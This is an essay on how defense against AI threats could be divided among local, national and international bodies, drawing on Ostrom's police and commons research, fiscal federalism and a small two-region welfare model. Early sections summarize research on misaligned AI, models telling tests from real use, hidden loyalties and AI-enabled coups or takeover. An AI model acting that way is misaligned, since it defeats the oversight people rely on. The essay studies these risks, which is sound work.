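# Polycentric governance and subsidiarity in collective defense against AI threats

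## The choice between one defender and many

Collective defense against artificial intelligence (AI) threats is the shared work of protecting people from AI systems that go wrong and from people who use AI to do harm. It ranges from examining a new model before its release to repairing the software of a small-town water plant. Companies, national agencies, local governments and utilities each do some of this work today, with no general agreement on who should do what.

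A single strong authority could lead collective defense against AI threats. Another option is polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centers act under shared rules and take account of each other. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, trace the idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, to the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom. In their definition, each center has limited powers of its own. Centers can also be nested, as when towns keep their powers within states or provinces, which keep theirs within a nation, and each larger unit does what the smaller ones cannot.

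Neither a wholly global nor a wholly local approach to AI risks looks complete. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, concludes that domestic regulation might deal with some risks while others may require international coordination. The difficulty lies in determining which risks belong in each group.

### Threats and defensive functions

Four kinds of threat take up most of the debate: misaligned systems, AI-aided cyberattack, AI-aided biological attack and mass persuasion.

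Misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. At worst, this leads to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet pose this risk. It also found that they were improving in relevant abilities and had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes dangerous behavior easier to miss. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability in every field, would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build it with anything like current methods. This forecast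 is about AI that does not yet exist, and it rests more on argument than observation. If it is even partly right, defenders may be unable to recover from a first failure.

The other three threats start with a person who means harm. AI systems can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them; in one competition cited by the *International AI Safety Report*, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in June 2026, in *Could a company overpower nations?*, that developers now have to rely on AI to find and patch such flaws fast enough. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons, but it is still unclear how much the need for materials and equipment holds attackers back. Experiments on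 persuasion had shown by the end of 2025 that AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but documented use for manipulation was not yet widespread.

Protecting people from AI threats takes many distinct tasks, or defensive functions, and they differ widely. One is fixing vulnerable software. A town's water utility runs its pumps on software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to cut off the supply. A technician has to install a corrected version on that town's machines at an hour when the pumps don't need them. Another function is testing new models from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Before a model's release, testers try to find out whether it would help a novice make a weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control. A third is shutting down a model that turns out to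 be dangerous when it is already in wide use. An authority's shutdown order has to reach every data center that runs the model, including any in countries whose governments disagree with the order.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a practical reason for making this choice task by task. Reformers waste time on individual firms when a safety measure requires international coordination, and on international agreements when organizations could carry out the measure alone.

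### Public goods, spillovers and economies of scale

Economists have three terms that help with the sorting.

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, and no walker uses up the light. Blomquist and colleagues point out that much of AI safety is a public good in this sense, since knowledge of how to make a model reliable can serve every country at once. People tend to supply too few public goods. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the rest of the world, so it has reason to spend less than everyone together would want and to wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding. States face the same temptation, and they also fear that a competitor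 will put the money it saves into offensive uses of AI.

Some inputs to safety, such as skilled testers and computing power, are not public goods. They are scarce, and an hour that a tester spends on one model can't be spent on another. So even where the benefit is global, somebody has to decide who gets these inputs.

A spillover is a benefit or harm that one unit's choice brings to others. For example, a town that empties its sewage into a river harms people downstream, who had no vote in the decision. AI produces spillovers over much longer distances. When a developer in one country releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody may download, the release affects people in every other country. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's.

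Economies of scale exist where the cost per unit falls as more is produced. A machine that paints center lines on roads is too expensive for one small town, but ten towns that share it pay little per mile. Testing a frontier model seems to offer similar savings, because the experts and equipment cost roughly the same whether one government uses the results or fifty do. Installing patches at water plants seems to offer less savings, since each plant needs its own visit.

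Large spillovers and economies of scale are both reasons to move a task to a bigger unit, but neither measures what people give up when they grant that unit the power to act.

### The dilemma

In a 1788 essay on the proposed American constitution (reproduced by the National Constitution Center), James Madison wrote that the framers of a government must first "enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself." Defending against AI threats makes both steps harder, because the threats may call for unusual powers, and AI could free whoever holds those powers from everyone else's control.

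Many separate defenders can duplicate work and still leave gaps. Ten agencies may each write their own tests for the same famous model while none of them examines an obscure one, so the public pays for similar work ten times and attackers can still exploit the gap. Strict rules in one place can also drive developers to places with weaker rules, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss as regulatory flight. Competition puts pressure on even careful developers. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17 percent if business goes on as usual. The study notes that under such conditions, developers who take precautions lose ground to rivals and are tempted to press governments for weaker rules. Some weapons may defeat local protection altogether. A town can repair its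 pumps, but it cannot keep out an engineered pathogen by itself, and scattered defenses would have to hold against every such weapon that advanced AI made easy to design.

Unity would ease several of these problems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single project would have no Western competitor to race, and it would give spies fewer ways in. Forethought is unsure how much safer this would be, because China might speed up in response and companies sometimes compete to be safer. Even so, it is dangerous to let each actor choose its own level of care when one careless actor can endanger everybody.

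A single defender strong enough to protect everyone would need AI at least as capable as any attacker's, a way to see what AI others are running, and the means to stop them. Such a defender could also dominate the people it protects. Cotra describes one way a company could reach that position. The top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another, but if AI speeds up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability. Neither human institutions nor rival systems could then defend against the leader's AI, and people would have to rely on that AI to protect them from itself. Police and armies would depend on the leading company, and if it had trained its model to obey its chief executive over the lawful chain of command, the government would in effect be employing foreign agents.

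Giving the job to a government does not remove the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three things that could let a small group seize power: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A sole defender has exclusive access by design. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company growing too strong and has the means to stop it.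 These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, so the ranking of the routes is more reliable than the exact figures. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that rulers with such an advantage would probably use it to entrench themselves, and that the harm could then last a very long time.

The 23 percent and the 14 to 17 percent can't be compared directly, because one figure assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, while the other describes competition and failing governance as they stand. In both cases, the worst outcome may be permanent. A catastrophe from uncontrolled AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, and so might a regime that no one else is strong enough to remove.

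Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that no one entity should be in charge, even for safety's sake, and that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence. He points to the McCarthy period and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. The threats from Soviet spies and terrorists were real, he writes, but in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. These examples are a good reason to distrust a defender who uses a real threat to justify unlimited power. They offer less guidance about threats from which a country could not recover, since the United States survived the McCarthy period and could reassess it afterward.

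The obvious remedies also conflict with each other. Keeping several AI companies about equally capable would stop any of them from becoming dominant, but Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves less room for work on alignment and control, and that nobody could engineer such a balance precisely. Cotra is more interested in legally requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to check compliance with both requirements, so even a plan for spreading power would need someone with the right to inspect every leading company.

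Several writers reject an all-or-nothing choice. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez think the AI community is splitting between two bad outcomes: power concentrated in a few laboratories, and powerful open models without adequate oversight. They ask how to take safety seriously while keeping innovation decentralized. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that countries coordinate on existential risks, basic rights and technical compatibility, and set their own policies on everything else. The proposal is attractive but too general to settle who may order a shutdown or what happens when a country refuses.

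Central control may also fail to protect people even when it works as planned. After Anthropic, a frontier developer, unveiled its Mythos model, American policy moved toward tighter control of powerful systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while diverting money and attention from fixing the weak computer systems that make AI-enabled attacks so dangerous. For example, a government might keep a model away from criminals for a year while a water utility keeps running its old software.

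### Three traditions

Three older bodies of thought address parts of this problem. Polycentric governance describes how many centers of decision-making can work together through contracts, competition and shared ways of settling disputes, and draws some of its evidence from studies of American police departments. Fiscal federalism is the branch of economics concerned with which level of government should supply and pay for each service. Spillovers and economies of scale favor a larger unit, while differences in local needs favor a smaller one. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, addresses the related fear of domination, arguing that thriving markets need limits on the state's ability to confiscate wealth and that federalism helped supply those limits in England and the United States. Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where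 lower ones cannot do the task well enough, and should help them do it. Whoever wants to move power upward must justify the transfer. For the town with the flawed pump software, polycentric governance concerns how the utility, the software maker and the national cyber agency will work together. Fiscal federalism concerns who should pay, given that a failure might also harm the next town. Under subsidiarity, the agency would have to justify taking over the utility's machines, including why sending a technician would not be enough.

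## Polycentric governance and the evidence from American policing

The utility, the software maker and the national agency in the pump example have no common superior. American metropolitan areas in the mid-twentieth century were similarly divided, on a larger scale. A big city's region might contain many suburbs, several counties and some special districts for single services such as water, each making its own decisions. Many reformers saw this arrangement as dysfunctional. They complained of overlapping jurisdictions and duplicated work, and wanted to merge these governments into one metropolitan government.

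### Many centers in one system

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), two political scientists and an economist, thought the reformers had condemned the arrangement before studying it. They called such a region polycentric and argued that its formally independent centers work as a system only to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and joint plans, and have some way of settling conflicts. Whether the centers in a particular region do this is a question of fact.

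In a 1961 article, Vincent Ostrom and colleagues declined to say in advance whether one government or many would serve a region better. They thought a single metropolitan government, nicknamed "Gargantua," was the right size for harbors, airports, mass transit and imported water but would be clumsy with smaller matters. A neighborhood might wait two or three years for a new sidewalk, even if the residents were paying for it. Small governments have the opposite trouble. Pasadena suffered severe smog, but no city in southern California covered the whole area where the smog formed. County air pollution districts took on the job, and when even the counties proved too small, the state took on more of it. A government has to be large enough to cover the whole problem it is trying to control. It should also produce the service cheaply, represent the people affected and respect local self-government,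 though Ostrom and his colleagues acknowledged that these aims sometimes conflict.

Polycentric governance differs from decentralization, though both put decisions close to the people who live with them. In a decentralized organization, a center delegates some of its authority and can take it back. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* describes the Chicago police of about 1970, who had 21 districts, each with a station that was a branch of the department, and one central office that dispatched every radio car. But the village of Phoenix, in the suburbs south of the city, hired its own officers and answered to its own voters, and no Chicago police chief could overrule it.

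In a hierarchy, a common superior settles disagreements. If two captains in the same police department disagree over who should patrol a park, the chief decides. Two independent towns with the same disagreement have to bargain, go to court or ask the state to change the law. Polycentric systems usually contain hierarchies, such as each town's police department under its own chief.

Federalism, which divides powers between a national government and states or provinces, is one way to create several centers of authority, but it leaves out much of how authority is divided within a metropolitan area. In the 1970s, for example, the city police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, patrolled a city of about 58,000 people, except for a university campus with some 1,600 residents, which had its own police. Polycentric governance can also include private bodies, such as a commercial laboratory that tests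 evidence for the police.

Anarchy here means many centers without shared rules. Elinor Ostrom studied a groundwater basin on the California coast from which cities, water companies and oil companies all pumped. Each had reason to keep pumping while the others did, and the water level fell until seawater began to seep in. The pumpers then met every month in a private association, fought over their shares in court and campaigned for a special district to refill the basin. They remained separate organizations throughout, but they now had shared rules and places to argue about them.

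### Who decides and who does the work

Much of the argument over size rests on treating provision and production as one job. Provision means deciding what service a community gets, how much of it, and who pays, while production means doing the work. A town council that votes to spray for mosquitoes has provided a service even if a private company does the spraying.

The city of Lakewood, near Los Angeles, put this distinction into practice when it incorporated in 1954. It bought most of its services from the county instead of building its own departments, and other new cities copied it. The county sold policing in units of one car on continuous patrol, with supporting services, at a set price. A city could buy more or fewer units, produce the service itself or, for work such as street sweeping, hire a private firm. Residents kept control over how much policing they got, while the county spread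 its costs over many customers.

Elinor Ostrom (1976) also argues, in *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale*, that the unit that pays for a service need not be the same size as the unit that produces it. A county or special district can finance a large agency that serves everyone while smaller communities pay for their own patrols, and a state can pay to train recruits for every department. A town's poverty is therefore not a sufficient reason to merge its police into a larger force, since a larger government could give the town money without taking over its department.

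This separation works best when the buyer can measure what it is buying. Lakewood could more easily check that a car was on patrol than that it prevented burglaries. Ostrom explains how the usual measures of policing can mislead. A department can raise its arrest figures by assigning more officers to minor offenses. It can also improve its clearance rate, the share of crimes it counts as solved, by offering a suspect a lesser charge for admitting to several old crimes. A town that hired a contractor to patch its pumps would face the same difficulty. It could confirm that the new software was running, but would find it harder to tell whether the plant could now withstand an attack.

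### Eight principles for sharing a resource

After the police studies, Elinor Ostrom turned to common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people away from these, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Many economists expected users to ruin such a resource unless a government controlled it or someone owned it privately. Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and found many communities that had managed for a long time without either. She first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and had to give up, because successful communities had wildly different ones. What the lasting systems shared, and the failed ones mostly lacked, was a set of more general features that she called design principles:

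1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they either are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for people who keep breaking the rules.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
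7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, people organize its governance in nested layers.

The eighth principle, nested enterprises, bears most directly on scale. Suppose twenty farmers take water from the same ditch, ten ditches branch off one canal, and several canals draw on one river. The farmers on a ditch can see who opened a gate out of turn, so they can run the daily schedule and fine a neighbor who cheats. They can't settle a quarrel with the farmers on the next ditch by themselves, because each side would be judging its own case. An association for the whole canal can divide the water among the ditches and repair the main gate. A river authority does the same among canals and may build a dam that no canal association could afford alone.

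Removing any layer causes problems. If there is only a river authority, an official many miles away has to find out who took water at night. If there are only ditch groups, each may keep order among its own members while farmers upstream leave no water for everyone downstream. Nesting gives each layer the problems whose effects reach about as far as its borders. It also depends on the seventh principle, because ditch groups no longer govern themselves if a river authority can rewrite all their schedules.

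Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that had checked the principles against real cases. About two-thirds supported the pattern that lasting systems follow most of the principles and failed ones don't. This is good evidence of a correlation but weaker evidence that a community can expect to succeed by adopting the principles, since people who already trust each other may find it easier both to write such rules and to sustain their fishery.

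Laboratory experiments ease that doubt. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people tokens to divide between a private account with a fixed return and a shared pool that paid less per token as the group put more in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64, and players who couldn't communicate put in even more. Players earned much more when they could talk face to face, although nothing enforced their promises. When they could fine each other but not talk, they reduced the overuse but lost much of the gain to the cost of the fines. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90 percent of the maximum possible return. Rules made without a central authority can therefore work even among people with no history together, at least in a small group whose members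 can talk and see how much the group has taken.

### How police work divided by scale

Policing resembles the defense of a community more closely than fishing does, and it was the first service on which Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested the case for consolidation at length. National commissions had been calling for fewer and larger departments since 1967. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker 1976) lists proposals to cut the number of agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 percent and to abolish departments below a minimum size of 10 to 50 full-time officers, depending on the proposal. None of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

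Their Police Services Study covered 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states. The team drew the areas at random, region by region, from the 200 that had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state. In 1974 and 1975 it collected information from about 1,200 agencies by interview, telephone and mail. The researchers treated each service separately. They distinguished direct services to the public, such as patrol, traffic control and criminal investigation, from auxiliary services to police departments, such as training and laboratory work.

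The two kinds of service had very different structures. Ostrom and colleagues counted 1,454 agencies that produced at least one direct service in the 80 areas, but only 83 laboratories that analyzed evidence for them. State agencies ran nearly half of these laboratories. Recruits trained with 213 organizations, including 31 regional academies, most of which local departments had set up together. Just 8 percent of the direct-service agencies analyzed their own evidence, and 15 percent trained their own recruits. Small departments sent their evidence to other organizations' laboratories, as did most large departments, although reformers had assumed that a small department either paid for its own laboratory or did without.

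Patrol stayed small and local. The study's summary report, Elinor Ostrom's *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), compares how many residents each officer had to cover at ten in the evening. The table gives the median for municipal departments of each size.

| Full-time officers in department | Residents per officer on the street at 10 p.m. | Residents per full-time officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1,623 | 776 |
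| 5 to 10 | 2,383 | 558 |
| 11 to 20 | 2,877 | 594 |
| 21 to 50 | 3,244 | 520 |
| 51 to 150 | 3,985 | 576 |
| More than 150 | 4,256 | 502 |

Relative to population, the largest departments employed the most officers but had the fewest on the street. A typical department of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street at the hour measured, compared with about an eighth in departments of more than 150. This was partly due to specialization, since the largest departments assigned only 56 percent of their officers to patrol, while those with 10 or fewer assigned nearly all of them. But large departments also had a smaller share of their patrol officers on the street at any one time, which Ostrom and colleagues suggest may be a disadvantage of size itself. Small departments had few full-time administrators, because most of their chiefs did police work themselves. Across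 the 467 departments with 10 or fewer full-time officers, fewer than 100 officers had full-time administrative jobs.

The economics of the two services explain most of this division. A laboratory needs expensive equipment, so each additional test lowers the average cost. Ostrom thought that even a whole metropolitan area might have too few cases to use one fully, and that the efficient scale might be a state or the nation. Homicide detectives also need many cases to become good at their work. Patrol offers few such savings. Police agencies spend 80 to 90 percent of their budgets on staff, and covering twice as many streets takes roughly twice as many officers, plus more layers of supervision. Officers also depend on residents to report crimes and talk to them, and residents of a large jurisdiction may be less willing to do so. The argument about laboratories was theoretical, because Ostrom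 had seen no study that compared the cost of a test in large and small ones. The argument about patrol had more evidence behind it, since studies of police spending had generally found that cost per resident rose with a department's size.

The small departments were less isolated than their critics supposed. Among patrol agencies, 86 percent sent emergency help across their borders and 91 percent received it. Half of those that did both had no formal agreement. Small municipal departments took part more often than large ones. Similar state laws made cooperation easier. Thirty-one states had passed the same act, which let officers from another state pursue a fleeing suspect across the state line and arrest them for a serious crime, and ten more had passed variations. Some areas, including Des Moines and Madison, had formed joint squads of detectives who trained together and went wherever a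 major case occurred.

Duplication was also rarer than expected. The researchers found no duplicated patrol in 42 of the 80 areas, and no duplicated investigation of burglaries or homicides in three-quarters of them. Agencies with overlapping territory usually divided the work. A small town's officers might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight and leave the rest of the night to the county sheriff. State police took the freeways, and military police in a town beside a base dealt only with soldiers. In the worst area, however, 79 percent of the places that received police service had duplicated patrols, although these places held only 48 percent of the people. Ostrom thought some duplication among laboratories and academies might be useful, because it gave a department a choice of supplier.

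The study counted two agencies in the same place as duplicating each other only if they neither took turns nor coordinated. This narrow definition is a fair way to find patrol cars doing the same job twice, but it would miss other kinds of waste, such as two neighboring towns each buying an expensive computer system they could have shared.

Departments with 10 or fewer officers made up nearly 60 percent of American municipal police departments but fielded only about 10 percent of the total patrol force on the street at ten in the evening. Abolishing them all would have changed little for a metropolitan area as a whole, while the communities they served would probably have seen fewer patrols. The reformers had focused on the wrong departments, and Ostrom and colleagues concluded that the hardest organizational problems were probably in the large ones.

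### What the police studies leave open

These figures do not measure whether people were safer. Ostrom warns against taking them as proof that small departments protect residents better, since nobody had shown what the additional officers on patrol achieved. Parks (1976) reports in *Police Patrol in Metropolitan Areas* that comparable data on police performance did not exist for the 80 areas, and that neither scholars nor police officers agreed on what to measure. He examined patrol levels instead, adjusting for population, land area and the number of officers. At ten in the evening, when an average of 15 percent of officers were on the street, an area with one more patrol agency per 100,000 residents had about 0.4 percentage points more of its officers on the street. The association is modest, and because it compares different places at one time, it can't show what would happen if a particular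 area merged its departments.

The sample also excluded the largest metropolitan areas and any that crossed a state line, the places where coordination should be hardest. Coordination might have been much worse in the New York region, which spans three states and has many more agencies.

Earlier comparisons came closer to measuring results. In Indianapolis, Elinor Ostrom's group compared small independent departments with a large city force in similar neighborhoods on either side of the boundary, and other researchers did the same in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Summarizing these studies of white, middle-class neighborhoods, Ostrom and Whitaker report that departments serving fewer than 20,000 people produced more at similar or lower cost than departments serving 200,000 to 450,000. Matching the neighborhoods matters because a big city has problems that a suburb doesn't, and a simple comparison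 of crime rates would attribute those problems to the city's police.

Comfortable suburbs might be well policed under any arrangement, so Ostrom and Whitaker also studied poor Black communities. They compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two small villages with Black elected officials, to three similar neighborhoods inside Chicago. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on police, paid its full-time officers around $400 a month and often lost the good ones to richer suburbs. Chicago spent more than fourteen times as much on policing each neighborhood and gave new recruits far more training. The researchers surveyed about 500 residents about their experiences with the police and their opinions of them. The villages did better on three of seven measures of experience and about the same on the other four. They also scored higher on four of eight ratings of police service and about the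 same on the rest.

Matching Chicago on such a budget is striking. The comparison may even have been slightly unfair to the villages, because more of their residents lived in public housing, and public housing tenants may generally judge public services more harshly. But the villages relied on the Cook County Sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, so their budgets understate the full cost of their policing. The study also covered only five neighborhoods in one region, and residents can be satisfied with their police without being safe. The findings make it hard to argue that a small force must provide poor service, but the village forces still depended on a larger agency.

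Community policing, in which officers work closely with the residents of a neighborhood, later spread across the country. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites later research suggesting that it had been generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable. The article attributes the failures to the strategic interplay of federal, state and local law enforcement rather than to Ostrom's ideas. Outside incentives could cause such failures. A formally independent department that relies on a federal grant still has reason to pursue the grant's goals, even when its residents would rather have an officer on foot in their street.

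That explanation is plausible, but defenders of local control could explain almost any local failure the same way, by blaming a higher government. Comparing similar departments that relied on federal money to different degrees would be a good test. Whatever the result, counting agencies, as the earlier studies did, can overstate local choice. A region with ninety police departments has much less local choice than that number suggests if most of them follow the priorities of the same funder.

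### From water and patrol cars to AI

Elinor Ostrom later extended her argument to climate change, and others have since extended it to AI. The papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply her principles to AI deal mostly with commons and with systems of many interacting AI agents, and less with defense against attack. Commons are the natural place to start. Blomquist and colleagues point out that skilled testers and computing power are scarce. Countries that shared a testing center would therefore face a problem much like that of the farmers on the canal. They would have to decide who could use the center, how to divide its time and what each country should contribute.

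Systems of AI agents also fit the principles fairly well. In an online market where agents buy and sell for their owners, the operator could admit only agents with a known owner, keep records that every participant can inspect, and restrict an agent slightly for a first violation and more for later ones. The agents' owners would want to preserve the market, much as fishers want to preserve a fishery.

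Defense is a harder case because three of the principles depend on conditions it may lack. Clear boundaries keep out people who have no right to fish, but an attacker can use a stolen or freely downloaded model without joining the group. Penalties that start low make sense for a first offense like taking some of a neighbor's water, but not for one that might release a pathogen. Monitoring by users works on a canal partly because the farmer who catches a thief gets more water. A developer that reports a rival's careless testing gains much less, because most of the safety benefit goes to the public, and the rival may respond by looking more closely at the developer's own testing.

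The police studies may therefore be the better guide for some defensive functions. They concern a service that protects people from others who mean harm, and they show small agencies doing the local work while a few large ones supplied what the small ones could not afford. A town's water utility could likewise rely on a national center to test models and find flaws, as Phoenix relied on the county for its laboratory, and still keep its own technician. However, policing and utility defense differ in how widely a single failure can spread. A burglary that one police department failed to prevent did not usually disable the department in the next town, whereas one flaw in widely used pump software could expose hundreds of utilities on the same night, including all the neighbors that would otherwise have sent help.

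## Fiscal federalism: local differences, spillovers and shared costs

When a single flaw exposes hundreds of water utilities, each utility's neglect endangers the others, which is a large spillover. Fiscal federalism gives a way to work out how large a spillover must be to justify moving a task to a higher authority, and what people lose when the task moves.

### The decentralization theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates set out the standard case for local choice in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralization theorem, quoted in full in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* (von Hagen, 2002), applies when central supply of a service saves no money and no jurisdiction's service affects people elsewhere. Total welfare is then at least as high, and typically higher, when each jurisdiction has the level of service that is efficient for its own residents than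 when all of them have any uniform level.

Suppose a riverside town needs a flood wall two meters high and a town on a hill needs none. A national standard of one meter leaves the riverside town exposed and makes the hill town pay for a wall it doesn't need. Each town could have built a one-meter wall without the standard, so requiring one can only hurt a town that would have chosen differently.

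The theorem compares local choice with a center that treats everyone alike, not with one that would build a high wall by the river and none on the hill. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, explains why he thought the second kind of center unlikely. Officials in a capital rarely know what people in each place want or what it would cost to supply. Even if they did, voters would make it politically hard for them to give some places more than others.

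Local control seems to make spending follow local needs. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, cite a reform in Bolivia that gave localities larger grants and more say over how to invest them, after which investment better reflected local demand. In Norway, the national government stopped dictating how localities divided a fixed grant among services, and their spending began to respond to local conditions. The Norwegian case better isolates the effect of local control because the size of the grant did not change. Neither case shows how much better off residents were.

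### Who benefits, who pays and who decides

Spillovers violate one of Oates's conditions. To deal with them, Olson (1969) proposed in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* that the same people should benefit from a service, pay for it and decide on it. If the benefits cross a border, the government that pays has no reason to count outsiders' gains, so it supplies too little of the service.

A jurisdiction can also be too large. Von Hagen calls it an "internality" when a service benefits a smaller area than the one that pays for it. If a national legislature had to approve every village's street lamps, most of the taxpayers funding a given lamp would never use it. The legislature might refuse a lamp that was well worth its cost to the village, or approve a wasteful one because the village's representative had traded votes for it.

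Fiscal equivalence therefore favors local government for some tasks and central government for others, and the pump example includes both kinds. Installing the patch mainly protects one town's customers, so they should pay for the technician and decide when the work is done. Finding the flaw protects every utility that runs the software, so all of them should share the cost. Taken literally, the rule would require a separate government for every service, each with its own borders, and the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger have proposed something close to this. Von Hagen accepts the principle but notes that running so many governments has its own costs, and suggests that existing governments can often cooperate instead.

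At the global scale, cooperation may be the only option. People in every country benefit when testers find a dangerous ability in a frontier model, but no government taxes all of them. Oates acknowledges that economists developed fiscal federalism for the nation-state and that it becomes more complicated even in the European Union. The EU's common budget is too small to do much of what a national treasury does. A world body for AI testing would have no tax base unless governments gave it one.

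### Why people can't move away from a global threat

People who hope to free-ride have reason to understate how much they want a public good. Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that this problem has a solution at the local level, because people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. Parents may pick a town that spends heavily on schools, while a golfer picks one with a municipal course. With enough towns to choose from, people can pick a combination of taxes and services much as they pick goods in a market.

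The argument needs strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. Their jobs must not limit where they live, so Tiebout assumes that everyone lives on dividends. Each town also has a best size, set by something fixed, such as a beach with room for a town of 13,000 people. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose them. One town's services must also not affect other towns.

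The evidence for this sorting is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report that people move to areas where toxic pollution has fallen. But Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that communities had become more alike, when sorting should have made them more different. Theorists have also shown that residents who vote on services and move freely can still end up in mixed communities of the wrong size.

Tiebout confined his argument to local spending. He gave the example of Dutch elm disease, where a town benefits if its neighbor sprays its trees, and allowed that large effects of this kind might call for some form of integration. People who think governments test frontier models too little cannot escape the risk by moving, since an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control could reach every town. Moving may even reward countries that neglect the common defense, because a family that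 left for a country that contributed nothing would keep most of the protection that others had paid for and would also save on taxes.

Companies can move too, and governments may weaken their rules for fear of losing them. Oates found limited evidence of such a race to the bottom. When the Reagan administration handed some responsibility for environmental protection to the states in the 1980s, the few studies of that period found no fall in spending on pollution control and no worsening of the environment. This is only partly reassuring for AI. If a state relaxed its pollution rules, its own residents would have breathed much of the extra smoke, whereas a country that hosts a careless AI developer might collect the tax revenue while most of the harm fell elsewhere.

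### Two regions and one spillover

A small invented example shows how local differences and spillovers pull against each other. Two regions buy defense against AI-aided attacks. The first is mostly farmland, and its residents value a unit of protection at 2. The second has a port and several hospitals, and its residents value a unit at 4. Call these values a₁ and a₂, and let g₁ and g₂ be the levels of defense that the regions buy. The spillover, k, is the share of a region's protection that depends on the other region's defense. Region i's net gain, with j as the other region, is:

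aᵢ[(1 − k)gᵢ + kgⱼ] − gᵢ²/2

The expression in brackets is region i's protection. At k = 0 it depends only on the region's own defense, and at k = 0.5 it depends equally on both regions' defenses. The last term is the cost, which rises faster than the level of defense because a region takes the cheapest measures first. The formula assumes that a strong effort in one region can make up for a weak effort in the other, which is not true of every kind of defense.

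If the regions choose separately, each keeps buying until another unit would cost as much as it brings its own residents. That unit brings them aᵢ(1 − k) and costs gᵢ, so each region chooses gᵢ = aᵢ(1 − k). Without a spillover, the farming region buys 2 units and gains 2, while the port region buys 4 units and gains 8. Total welfare, the sum of the two gains, is 10. As k rises, both regions buy less, since each ignores what its defense does for the other. Putting their choices into the formula gives:

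Total welfare = 10(1 − k)² + 16k(1 − k) = 10 − 4k − 6k²

Now suppose a central government sets one level, g, for both regions. Each region then has g units of protection no matter where they come from, so total welfare is 6g − g², which doesn't depend on k. Welfare is highest at g = 3, where it equals 9. Without a spillover, each region loses 0.5 compared with local choice, because the farming region has to buy more protection than it wants and the port region can't buy enough.

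The two arrangements are equally good where 10 − 4k − 6k² = 9, which gives a k of about 0.19. Local choice is better below that point. Once neighbors supply more than about a fifth of a region's protection, free-riding does more harm than uniformity, so the uniform center is better.

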